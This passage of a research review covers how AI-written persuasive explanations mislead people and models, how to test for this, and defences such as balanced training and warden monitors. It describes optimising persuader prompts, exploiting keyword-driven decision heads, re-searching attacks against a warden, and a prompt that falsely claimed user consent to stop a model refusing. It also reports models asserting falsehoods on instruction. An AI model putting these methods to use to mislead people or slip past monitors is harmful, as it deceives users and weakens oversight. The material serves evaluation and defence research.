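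People often have time to look things up, which none of these tests allowed. Recchia and colleagues gave freelancers 48 two-option questions each and let them research the answers online. The freelancers estimated the probability of each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and again after about 20 minutes of research. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always.

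The research increased participants' confidence even in wrong answers, but less than in right ones, so they weren't simply deferring to the model. Yet their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant who had accepted a wrong legal answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

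Half of the participants also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. These questions did not improve accuracy. Specialists reviewed the questions for problems GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged that only 39% of them were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

GPT-4's wrong answers in this experiment were ordinary errors, not deliberate persuasion. Nobody had assigned it those answers or designed its text to hold up when people searched online. Online sources may also have been misleading on the questions it got wrong, and no comparison group researched the questions without seeing its answers. The experiment shows that 20 minutes with a search engine is a weak safeguard for non-specialists, even against ordinary errors. It is unknown whether an optimised argument would mislead people more. A persuader might choose claims that are easy to confirm, or invent one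 that a quick search would disprove.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments compared an optimised prompt with its baseline. Most used some form of selection, but little of it was aimed at changing people's minds.

| Experiment | How the text was selected | What people did | Comparison without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Small models removed texts that broke the framing or scored lowest for trust | Rated trust | None |
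| Danry and colleagues | Best of five for relevance to the headline and lack of repetition, then manual checks | Rated truth before and after | Bare label |
| Palta and colleagues | Four people chose GPT-4o's texts over those of three other models | Rated plausibility | Ratings from an earlier study |
| Liu and colleagues | None; the model wrote live messages | Chose an answer for money | People working alone |
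| Recchia and colleagues | None; the model gave its own answers | Estimated probabilities | Estimates before seeing the answer |

The filter used by Fan and colleagues is a mild form of optimisation, since it removes the least trusted texts without searching for better ones. They did not test the discarded texts on people, so nobody knows whether the filter raised human trust. In the political study by Hackenburg and colleagues, both a prompt and a trained selector increased the effect on people, but political issues have no answer key. Their results make it plausible that optimisation against people would also work on factual questions, but do not show how large the effect would be.

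A direct test would randomly assign people to answer the same questions under five conditions:

- The question alone.
- An explanation of the wrong answer from the baseline prompt.
- An explanation of the wrong answer from the optimised prompt.
- An explanation of the right answer from the baseline prompt.
- An explanation of the right answer from the optimised prompt.

Suppose 30% of people choose the assigned wrong answer without an explanation, 42% after a baseline explanation and 50% after an optimised one. Persuasion then accounts for 20 percentage points, 8 of which come from optimisation.

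The last two conditions, in which the persuader argues for the correct answer, are the control. If the optimised prompt also raises accuracy there, say from 82% to 90%, it has made the persuader better at arguing in general. If accuracy stays at 82%, the gain is specific to wrong answers. A sixth condition that states the wrong answer without an explanation would be useful, because much of the effect on headlines came from the label.

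Participants should choose an answer and earn money for getting it right. They lose nothing by rating a wrong explanation highly, and people on a flat hourly rate, as in the experiments by Danry and by Palta, have little reason to question a plausible text. Paying for correct answers also makes it more tempting to look them up, so the evaluator has to either forbid this, as Liu and colleagues did, or allow it for everyone and record how long people spend on it.

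If participants answer the question before they see the explanation, the evaluator can calculate a flip rate. But people may stick to an answer once they have given it, which would make the explanation look less persuasive. Having a separate group answer the question without the explanation avoids this problem but gives only the persuasion rate. The evaluator could ask a randomly chosen half of the participants for a first answer and check whether this affects their final answers.

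The test uses the same length limit for both prompts, so it measures the gain at only one length. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that restricting length can make a text less persuasive, so a longer limit might produce a different result.

Because people learn whether to trust a persuader, each participant should see only a few explanations, with right and wrong answers mixed. The evaluator should report results from each participant's first question separately, since no earlier explanation can have affected them. The final test should exclude anyone whose ratings guided the search, for the same reason that it uses held-out questions. Participants must also consent and be debriefed.

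Such a test would have to be fairly large. In the quiz experiment, each participant faced about five attempts by Claude to promote a wrong answer, and individual persuasion rates had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. With that much variation, an evaluator would need about 160 people for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain in persuasion towards wrong answers, and about 630 to detect a 5-point gain. Comparing the gains for wrong and right answers would take even more people.

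## Using the explanations to test a model's resistance

An evaluator can argue for a wrong answer in one conversation and for the right answer to the same question in a new one, because a language model can start each conversation afresh. Comparing the two results helps show whether the model resists false arguments because it recognises them or only because it rarely changes its answer.

### The procedure

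1. Ask the receiver each question several times with nothing to read, and record its usual answer.
2. If that answer is right, open a new conversation, show an explanation for one specific wrong option, and ask the question again.
3. If the usual answer is wrong, open a new conversation, show an explanation for the right option, and ask again. This is the correct-side control, so the persuader, prompt and length limit stay the same.
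4. On the questions that the receiver got wrong, also argue for a different wrong option in another new conversation.
5. Repeat the test with a neutral text of similar length, and with a bare assertion of the assigned answer.

The neutral text shows how often the receiver changes its answer without being given a reason to. The second wrong option is included because a receiver is probably less confident in its wrong answers and may change them whatever the argument. If it switches to the second wrong option as often as to the right one, it is not distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

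The test measures a flip rate and an *acceptance rate*, the share of initially wrong answers that the receiver corrects after reading an argument for the right one. Suppose three receivers each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the evaluator argues against every first answer, so its argument is wrong on 70 questions and right on 30.

| Receiver | Flip rate | Acceptance rate | Right answers at the end |
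|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| Accepts every argument | 100% | 100% | 30 |
| Usually recognises the right answer | 10% | 80% | 87 |

The receiver that never changes its answer has a perfect flip rate, but it would keep all 30 of its mistakes whatever evidence it saw. An evaluator who looked only at flip rates would rank it above the receiver that ends with 17 more right answers.

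### Misleading and corrective arguments

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, built a test called DuET-PD that measures both rates. They took 1,300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 946 from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, keeping only safety questions with a single safe option. They used half the questions for training and half for testing. GPT-4o-mini picked the most plausible wrong option for each question and wrote most of the arguments, using six techniques such as citing evidence, invoking experts and appealing to emotion. Every message began by stating that the assigned option was correct, and a seventh version contained only that statement.

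Receivers that started with the right answer got three misleading messages, and those that started with a wrong one got three corrective messages. After each message, the software repeated the original question in a side exchange, as in FARM. The table gives percentages after the third message, averaged over the seven versions. DuET-PD counts a change to any wrong option as a flip.

| Receiver | Knowledge: flip rate | Knowledge: acceptance rate | Safety: flip rate | Safety: acceptance rate |
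|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1 | 85.3 | 12.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 96.4 | 24.4 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.8 | 85.0 | 44.1 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted almost any explanation on knowledge questions. On safety questions it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, as did four of the other six open-weight models. GPT-4o had a low flip rate on safety questions, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the corrections, so the flip rate alone doesn't show that it is robust. The rejection figure is imprecise because GPT-4o initially got only about 70 of the safety questions wrong.

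On knowledge questions, GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 34 points higher than its flip rate. Some of this gap may reflect weaker confidence in its wrong answers. DuET-PD can't rule this out because it has no condition that argues for a second wrong option. GPT-4o kept about 49% of its initially correct answers. The paper describes it as keeping its correct position in only 27.3% of cases, but that figure is its final accuracy over all the questions, including those it got wrong at the start.

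The arguments added little to the effect of repetition. For the two OpenAI models, repeating the assigned answer produced a flip rate of 32.2%, and adding evidence raised it to 40.9%. For the seven open-weight models, repetition alone produced a flip rate of 76.0%, and none of the six techniques exceeded it.

### The same argument from a user and before a judge

A receiver may also yield because it tends to agree with users who object. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, seven of the eight models gave up right answers more readily when a user made the conflicting argument than when the model was asked to compare that argument with its own answer. The flip rate averaged 45% when the user objected and 31% in the neutral comparison.

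The models also corrected fewer of their wrong answers in the neutral comparison, 56% instead of 66%, so the gap between the two rates widened only slightly, from 21 points to 25. Acting as a judge made the models less likely to switch answers overall, but only slightly better at telling when they should. Evaluators therefore need to test a model in the role it will be used in.

The quality of the reasoning had some influence. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score both sides' reasoning on a 25-point scale in 319 of the conversations. On average, the user's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher than the model's when the model switched, and 2.6 points lower when it didn't. These differences varied by about 7 points from case to case, so quality didn't reliably predict whether the model would switch in any one conversation.

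### What happens inside the model

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, looked for the parts of a model that switch its answer. They studied four open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using FARM questions that have a specific wrong answer. Each prompt placed either a persuasive argument or a neutral sentence before four answer options.

The parts that mattered were *attention heads*, which select earlier positions in the text and copy information from them to the position the model is working on. Sun and colleagues ran a model on the persuasive prompt but replaced one head's output with its output on the neutral prompt. If the right answer became much more likely, that head had helped cause the error. One of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3 8B had by far the largest effect. The other three models also had only one or two such *decision heads*.

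Sun and colleagues reconstructed the process in three steps:

- Heads in earlier layers pick up keywords in the argument, such as the name of the wrong answer, and alter the model's internal representation of the options.
- The alteration changes a score attached to each option. The option with the highest score attracts most of the decision head's attention.
- The decision head copies the identity of that option to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

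Sun and colleagues tested each of these steps by intervening in it. Restoring only where Llama's decision head attended, without changing the information available there, raised the probability of the right answer by 42 percentage points, and restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47. Artificially increasing any option's score made the models choose that option more often. Copying the earlier heads' activity from a run with disguised keywords into the persuasive run made the right answer more likely again.

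The decision head therefore copies whichever option it attends to, without weighing the argument. Sun and colleagues also ran a separate test in which new evidence justified a change of answer, and the same heads were among the most influential, so they aren't dedicated to persuasion. Persuasive text seems to work through the mechanism these models ordinarily use to choose an option based on context.

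### Flips that come from naming the option

If keywords can redirect a decision head, a model may switch its answer in a multiple-choice test because the argument names the wrong option rather than because the argument is good. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the literal name of the wrong answer from 4,401 arguments, for example by replacing "Herodotus" with "the Father of History". The table shows how often an argument moved a model from an initially right answer to the assigned wrong one.

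| Receiver | Answer named | Answer only described | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 42.5% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 30.2% | 16.6% | 45% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 54.6% | 29.3% | 46% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.0% | 21.0% | 60% |

The name affected every model, but none depended on it entirely. The remaining flips aren't necessarily due to good reasoning, since a description such as "the Father of History" still identifies one option.

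This creates an opportunity for a prompt optimiser. A prompt that makes the persuader name the assigned answer five times instead of twice might raise the persuasion rate without improving the argument. The bare assertion catches only part of this, because it usually names the answer once. An evaluator can add three checks:

- Count how often each prompt's explanations name the assigned answer.
- Test copies that describe the answer without naming it.
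- Test copies with the same names and keywords but with the sentences shuffled, so that the reasoning no longer holds together.

If the optimised prompt keeps its lead over the baseline when the sentences are shuffled, the lead doesn't come from the reasoning. The evaluator can also ask the question without answer options. Sun and colleagues studied only multiple-choice questions, and it is unknown whether the same heads control free-form answers.

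### Results on models from 2026

In Maritaca AI's *Persuasion by artificial intelligence*, models pressed one another over five turns to write essays against scientific consensus. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one in 51% of conversations, Qwen3.5-397B in 24% and Grok 4.20 in 11%. These rates measure compliance, and they don't show that any model changed its answer, because nobody asked the models afterwards whether the essay's claim was true.

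Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of the model's ability to persuade. A version without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns, and its score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful-manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems too easy to separate strong models and the targets were simulated. By contrast, it had found that the equivalent version of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, was well below the capability needed to run such an operation on its own.

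The September card also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. This is relevant to an evaluator who needs a persuader that will defend a wrong quiz answer. But neither result shows how well the model resists someone else's false argument. To measure that, an evaluator has to run the test with the model as the receiver.

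### Training on persuasive examples

One defence is to train a model on false arguments and reward it for rejecting them. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) showed early on that models trained only to resist persuasion do poorly at accepting it when they should.

The researchers had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, so each discussion branched. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer in the branches that followed it. A reply that merely disagreed could therefore score well if it led to the right answer later. The researchers paired better replies with worse ones and trained models to prefer the better ones. They trained the balanced version on equal numbers of examples of resisting a false argument and accepting a true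 one.

The table shows the percentage of right answers that Llama-3.1-70B gave on new discussions, half of which called for resistance and half for acceptance.

| Training | Should resist | Should accept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training a model only for resistance destroyed its ability to accept corrections and didn't improve its resistance on this test. The results varied a lot between training runs, and some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions.

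Another of their tests shows how a flip-based measure can hide such damage. When a user only asked whether the model was sure, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%. The resistance-trained model lost only 0.4 points, but training had already lowered its accuracy to 44% before the challenge. The model with balanced training stayed at 73%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a smaller model with balanced training decided when to switch answers. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict 96% of its decisions. The model had apparently learned to choose the more plausible answer rather than to assess the argument. Such a model should resist arguments for absurd answers but remain vulnerable to arguments for plausible ones, so a test that uses randomly chosen wrong answers could make the training look more effective than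 it is.

Tan and colleagues compared similar methods a year later, using Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the flip rate followed by the acceptance rate, in percent.

| Version | Knowledge questions | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.7 / 98.7 | 94.2 / 71.7 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 94.8 / 98.6 | 81.1 / 87.3 |
| Training to resist only | 6.6 / 14.4 | 0.7 / 1.2 |
| Training to resist and accept | 73.5 / 89.4 | 14.0 / 70.3 |

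On safety questions, the model trained only to resist behaves almost exactly like the receiver that never changes its answer. Balanced training worked well on these questions, but the model still lost nearly three quarters of its right answers on knowledge questions. This may be because safe options resemble one another, so a model can learn to recognise them, while knowing one fact about chemistry doesn't help with the next. Consistent with this, balanced training raised the model's accuracy before any persuasion from 72% to 89% on safety questions, but left it unchanged on knowledge questions.

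Huang and colleagues trained six models, each on 400 examples of arguments that had previously misled it. Robustness scores rose from 60.1 to 98.6 for GPT-4o-mini and from 35.7 to 79.3 for Mistral 7B, but only from 13.1 to 13.7 for Llama 3.3-70B. Instructing the models to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments worked better than training for Llama (39.2) and nearly as well for GPT-4o-mini (95.0). These scores come only from arguments for wrong answers, so a model could score 98.6 either by recognising false arguments or by ignoring all arguments. Distinguishing between the two requires a control test with arguments for correct answers.

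Sun and colleagues tried a much narrower repair that slightly changes how the decision heads allocate attention. On new questions, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model, and preserved at least 95% of the right answers the models gave without persuasion. Because the same heads also help a model use good evidence, this repair needs a correct-side control as well.

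### Asking for stated confidence

Huang and colleagues tested whether models hold their ground better when asked to state their confidence, since people who express an attitude repeatedly tend to defend it more firmly. When models attached a confidence score from 0 to 5 to each answer, average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and data set. GPT-4o-mini lost 18.7 points on average.

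Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B mostly improved, but their robustness scores would also rise if asking for confidence lowered their initial accuracy, because they would then have fewer correct answers to lose.

Stated confidence may still be a useful warning sign. In conversations that ended with a changed answer, confidence started at about 4.2 and fell from turn to turn before the change. Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring confidence separately from generating the answer, so that asking about it doesn't weaken the model.

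### A second model that warns the user

Another defence is to add an adviser and leave the receiver unchanged. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second model, the *warden*, that reads a conversation as it happens and sends the user private advice if it detects manipulation, but can't block or rewrite anything.

Each of 120 participants made four decisions with an AI assistant: whom to hire, where to invest, which strategy to present to a board, and whether to give a coding assistant access to their files. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant to a fund with high fees. The assistant was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

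The manipulative assistant succeeded in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios. In the hiring scenario it was 19 points, which was not statistically significant. No group decided without an AI assistant, so the 65.4% includes people who would have made the same choice anyway. This doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without a warden.

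The honest assistants served as a correct-side control. Participants talking to them made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. The warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' merits for steering, and treated an honest broker's interest in expected returns as suspicious. When half the assistants are manipulative, as in the experiment, the warden prevents far more bad decisions than it causes. If only one assistant in 20 were manipulative, it would prevent about 1.8 bad decisions per 100 conversations and cause about 8.2.

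Wachowiak and colleagues also simulated 14 scenarios with models as receivers, using model families that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Wardens reduced the manipulators' success from 34.7% to 12.3%, and honest assistants' success by 14.8 points. A warden no more capable than the receiver did nearly as well as one as capable as the manipulator (13.5% against 10.8%). Instructing the receiver to be sceptical was also competitive, although several wardens did better. This instruction is a necessary baseline because it performs competitively without a second model.

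### Re-optimising the persuader against the defence

In all these tests, the researchers added the defence without changing the persuader's instructions or arguments. The manipulative assistants could respond to the user, but the researchers did not search for a strategy that worked when a warden was monitoring the conversation. Sun and colleagues warn that defences designed around known attacks may be less effective against new forms of persuasion.

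An optimised persuader makes this problem worse, because its prompt may not work on other receivers, and a receiver with a new defence is in effect another model. Even a useless change, such as further training on unrelated text, might make the old prompt less effective and look like protection. An evaluator can check for this by making such a change and measuring how far the persuasion rate falls.

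The best test of a defence is to run the optimiser again on the defended model. Suppose an optimised prompt persuades the original model on 50% of held-out questions and the defended model on 20%. If a new search with the same number of attempts finds a prompt that persuades the defended model on 45%, the defence mostly weakened the first prompt. It reduced the model's vulnerability to this kind of search by only 5 percentage points, not 30. If the new search reaches only 22%, the evaluator has much better evidence that the defence works.

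Several conditions make the comparison fair:

- The search against the defended model gets at least as many attempts as the original search, and starts from both the baseline prompt and the old winning prompt.
- The optimiser's score comes from the whole defended system. With a warden, that means the receiver's answer after it has read the warden's advice.
- The final test uses new questions and includes the correct-side control, since a defence can also defeat the new persuader by making the receiver stubborn.
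- If the developer then trains the model on the new arguments, the evaluator searches again.

The evaluator should also read the new arguments, because a defence may change how the persuader misleads without changing how often. If a warden catches invented evidence, the persuader could still mislead by selecting true facts, as in the argument for Mercury. A warden can catch that argument only if it has learned about the greenhouse effect and detects that the argument leaves it out.

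## Ethical rules for making, testing and releasing the material

Every successful search produces an instruction that makes a language model better at writing misleading arguments, and the instruction still works after the test is over. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a test is worth the risk of misuse, whom to test, and how much of the material to publish.

### Arguments for and against building it

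The main argument for building the material is that nobody can fix a weakness they haven't found, and a weak test gives false reassurance, as Ni's bare note would have done. Fan and colleagues make this case in their ethics appendix, writing that withholding their findings "would leave critical vulnerabilities unexamined".

Finding a weakness in a model can protect people before its developer repairs it, because users who know about the weakness can check the model's answers independently. This matters because the repairs so far, such as balanced training, are only partial. It is a good reason to publish a flip rate but a much weaker reason to publish the prompt, since a hospital doesn't need the prompt to decide that its staff should check AI explanations.

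The main argument against this research is that researchers create the thing they warn about. A prompt is a short text that anyone can copy, and it works as well for a fraudster as for an evaluator. Reedi and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their method to train models that "manipulate other systems or bypass safeguards".

Researchers usually reply that a fraudster gains little from the material, because current models will write persuasive falsehoods on request. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They instructed GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. With its ordinary safeguards, the model tried to persuade in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. A version with almost all safeguards removed raised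 it by 13.6 points, which was not significantly more. However, the newer GPT-5.2 refused almost every time, so a plain request does not work with all current models.

The reply also weakens as optimisation becomes more effective. The gain in persuasion rate is the study's main finding, and it is also a rough estimate of how useful the prompt would be to someone who wanted to mislead people. Researchers who present the gain as important in the abstract can't then dismiss it as negligible in the ethics statement.

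How dangerous a prompt is depends partly on the receiver used in the search. Prompts fitted to people's reactions are more dangerous than prompts fitted to one model's quirks, which may have little effect on other models or on people. Evaluators don't need prompts fitted to people's reactions to test a model, so the case for building the material is strongest when both the search and the test use only models.

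### Consent when the study depends on deception

People have to consent to an experiment, but telling them everything would ruin this one, because a participant who knew that the next explanation defended a wrong answer would reject it. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites two misinformation researchers, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who argue that some studies are impossible without deception because suspicion changes how people respond. Murphy and Greene also say that researchers must tell people at the outset that they are taking part in research, get explicit consent to use their data, and take steps to avoid harming them.

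In practice, the researcher can conceal which explanations are false, but not the fact that there is an experiment or that some of its content may mislead. Two studies from 2026 concealed other things and still obtained consent:

- *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment whose consent process disclosed the length of the study, the pay and the possibility of exposure to persuasive information. Software alerted the research team at once to sensitive or unsafe exchanges.
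- When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with expert human persuaders, they did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. Participants gave informed consent, and the researchers had approval from an Oxford ethics committee and a review board at the UK AI Security Institute.

An ethics board (in the US, an institutional review board) weighs the risk to participants against the value of the study and asks whether the deception is necessary. Yale and Columbia deemed the eight-week experiment exempt, meaning it fell into a low-risk category that doesn't need full board review. For brief, harmless behavioural studies that deceive people about their purpose, US federal rules allow this exemption only if participants agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them.

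After the test, the researcher must hold a *debriefing* to explain to participants what was false and why the study concealed it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism, the debriefing disclosed the model's instructions and warned that language models can give inaccurate information. Fan and colleagues list consent, anonymity and limited exposure among their safeguards, but not a debriefing. Each of their participants saw 30 wrong answers, some about medicine.

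### Whether a correction undoes the damage

Costello and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on debriefing. After the model had argued for a conspiracy theory, they told participants that it had misled them, and an AI rebutted each false claim in a second conversation. In the experiment without safeguards, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the persuasion. With the standard model, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the persuasion, then fell to 10% after the correction.

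These results are encouraging, but they were measured in the same session as the persuasion. People who have just learned that a machine lied to them may report the belief they think the researchers want, and the effect of the correction may fade faster than the effect of the argument. Some individuals may also remain persuaded even when the average belief falls below its starting point. Researchers would have to contact participants again some weeks later to find out.

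An earlier paper by Costello and two colleagues, published in *Science* in 2024, reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. It concerned beliefs that people already held, not ones that an experiment had just strengthened. The journal has since flagged the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers reported the problems themselves, and *Science* is evaluating their reanalysis, which gives results of similar size.

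A debriefing that rebuts false claims may also leave some effects in place. The persuasion raised belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversation had not mentioned, and it raised trust in AI. Some misleading explanations contain almost nothing to rebut. In the argument for Mercury, only the conclusion is false, so the debriefing has to explain the greenhouse effect as well as give the right answer.

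Researchers can also reduce the harm in advance by forbidding the model to fabricate claims. When Costello and colleagues instructed the standard model to use only accurate information, the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. A test with this restriction underestimates how persuasive an unrestricted model could be, but that may be acceptable for many purposes.

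### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling them, the moderators or Reddit. The accounts posted 1,783 comments according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, but the archive the moderators later released contains 1,532.

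The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, a model judge compared them in a knockout tournament, and the software posted the winner. This is best-of-N sampling, used on people who had not agreed to take part. In one condition, another model first read the person's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The instructions for this profiling, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, presumably to stop the model from refusing.

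The researchers defended the experiment in a note to the moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They said that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but considered the topic important enough to justify doing so. One could also argue that a hostile government would not ask for consent either, so only a covert test shows what it could achieve.

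Members had invited arguments from other people, though, not made-up testimony from software. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found that 43% of the released comments claimed a personal, professional or social identity. All of those claims were false, because models had written the comments. The researchers' manual check had evidently not treated a false identity as a harm.

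In the draft, 17% to 18% of AI comments in the two best conditions changed the poster's view, compared with about 3% of human comments. However, the researchers had excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts because these had since been deleted, and the human figure comes from ordinary forum activity, not a randomised control group. Basing replies on personal profiles, the most intrusive part of the study, also achieved little. These replies succeeded 18.0% of the time, compared with 16.8% for replies without profiles, a difference well within the margin of error.

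There were alternatives to experimenting on people without their consent. OpenAI had tested persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without involving its members. That method can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind, but the eight-week field experiment studied covert persuasion on people who had agreed to take part. Consent may make participants more watchful, so the results should be interpreted with care, but this is not a reason to do without consent.

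Accounts of the ethics review conflict. According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. A university spokeswoman told Retraction Watch (*AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025) that the committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and considered it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow all of it. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a University of Melbourne commentary, adds that the approved plan used arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalised ones without seeking new approval.

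Responsibility is also in dispute. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students worked on the project while it ran. Yet it issued the principal investigator a formal warning. The university first told the moderators that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. After the public reaction, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish, and the ethics committee said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments of this kind. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands.

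Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, pointed out that a study in a public forum may cause members to stop trusting that they are talking to people, and the forum depends on that trust. Individual consent forms don't cover this harm, so the study needs the agreement of the community's moderators as well as of the people it targets.

### Choosing the questions

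The harm that remains if a debriefing fails depends largely on the topic.

| Topic | Harm if the false belief lasts | What a test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Usually slight | Exact persuasion and flip rates, but with little at stake for the participant |
| Medicine | Possibly serious, if someone delays treatment or takes a wrong dose | Whether people accept errors in a field where they normally rely on experts |
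| Politics | Can affect votes and spread to other people | Changes of attitude, but often not errors, because many questions have no answer key |

Trivia questions are the obvious first choice, and they are usually enough for comparing two prompts. They may not show how people behave when a mistake has consequences for them. Paying participants for correct answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

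Medical questions differ greatly in risk. A false belief about how the epiglottis moves, the subject of Fan and colleagues' sample question, won't make swallowing less safe, but a false belief about whether to stop a drug could cause harm. Researchers can use anatomy or the history of medicine to test whether people defer to medical-sounding text, and keep questions about treatment for experiments on models. If a study with people needs a treatment decision, researchers can invent the disease and its drugs, so that a lasting false belief won't affect anyone's real treatment.

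Political questions are unsuitable for measuring how often people accept a known wrong answer, and their potential for harm is high. They are better suited to studying how a model's influence varies with a person's stance. *The AI's Poker Face* used feminism for this purpose because opinions on it are polarised. Researchers can't correct an opinion as they can correct a fact, so the study gave participants resources on the subject instead.

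Conspiracy theories fall in between. In Costello and colleagues' fact-checking, 91% of the theories participants chose were rated false, so a correction was usually possible. However, participants picked theories they already found partly credible, which makes a failed correction more likely to matter to them.

### What the published studies released

Researchers have taken very different approaches to release, even with similar risks.

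| Study | Prompts | Code and data |
|---|---|---|
| Reedi and colleagues | All 35 starting prompts | Code public |
| Wei and colleagues | Prompt formats | Code and training settings public |
| Fan and colleagues | A typical prompt and definitions of the strategies | Survey and sample questions public, raw responses withheld |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Part of the replication materials | All code and replication materials public |
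| Costello and colleagues | Wording of the accuracy instruction | All conversations from the first experiment public |

The ethics statements don't always match the practice. Fan and colleagues say that they "avoid releasing executable tools, prompts, or templates" that would enable deceptive explanations, but later in the same appendix they say that they show the prompt used in the experiment. Wei and colleagues note that they never told their models to misbehave, and they expect their findings to "support the safer design and deployment" of persuasive systems. They do not list the trained weights among the materials they released. Withholding the weights gives limited protection, though, because anyone with half a dozen suitable processors could train a similar persuader using the public code and settings.

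Open materials have clear benefits. The 2025 political study had approval from three review bodies and consent from its participants, and other researchers can check its analysis. The archive of Reddit comments let Jaidka and Ahmed examine what the accounts had written. But this partial release doesn't identify the model or condition behind each comment, so they could not compare the personalised replies with the others.

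Other people may also turn a paper into something its authors never released. Promptfoo's *AI Persuasion Trust Attack* (2026), an entry in a public database of language-model vulnerabilities, turns the framework from the study by Fan and colleagues into a usable fill-in template for justifying a wrong medical diagnosis. It also suggests defences, such as automatic checks on citations. The entry exaggerates the evidence for the attack. It claims that users trust its sample output almost as much as a correct diagnosis, but that output is a simulated example which no one in the study saw.

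Withdrawing a publication doesn't remove the copies other people have already made. The Zurich researchers closed public access to their draft, but Retraction Watch had already saved a copy and linked to it.

### Releasing in stages

A researcher can divide the material by how much it helps someone reproduce the finding and how much it helps someone mislead people:

1. **Publish the method.** This includes the objective, the search procedure, the number of prompts tried, and the models used. The receiver's and judge's prompts belong here too, since they deceive nobody.
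2. **Publish the results.** Persuasion rates, flip rates and refusals should come with the outcome for each question, so that readers can recalculate the gain and its interval without seeing the arguments.
3. **Publish a few explanations.** Each should come with its correction, and none should concern a decision that could injure someone.
4. **Restrict the winning prompt.** Researchers can share it with developers and with other teams that agree to conditions on its use.
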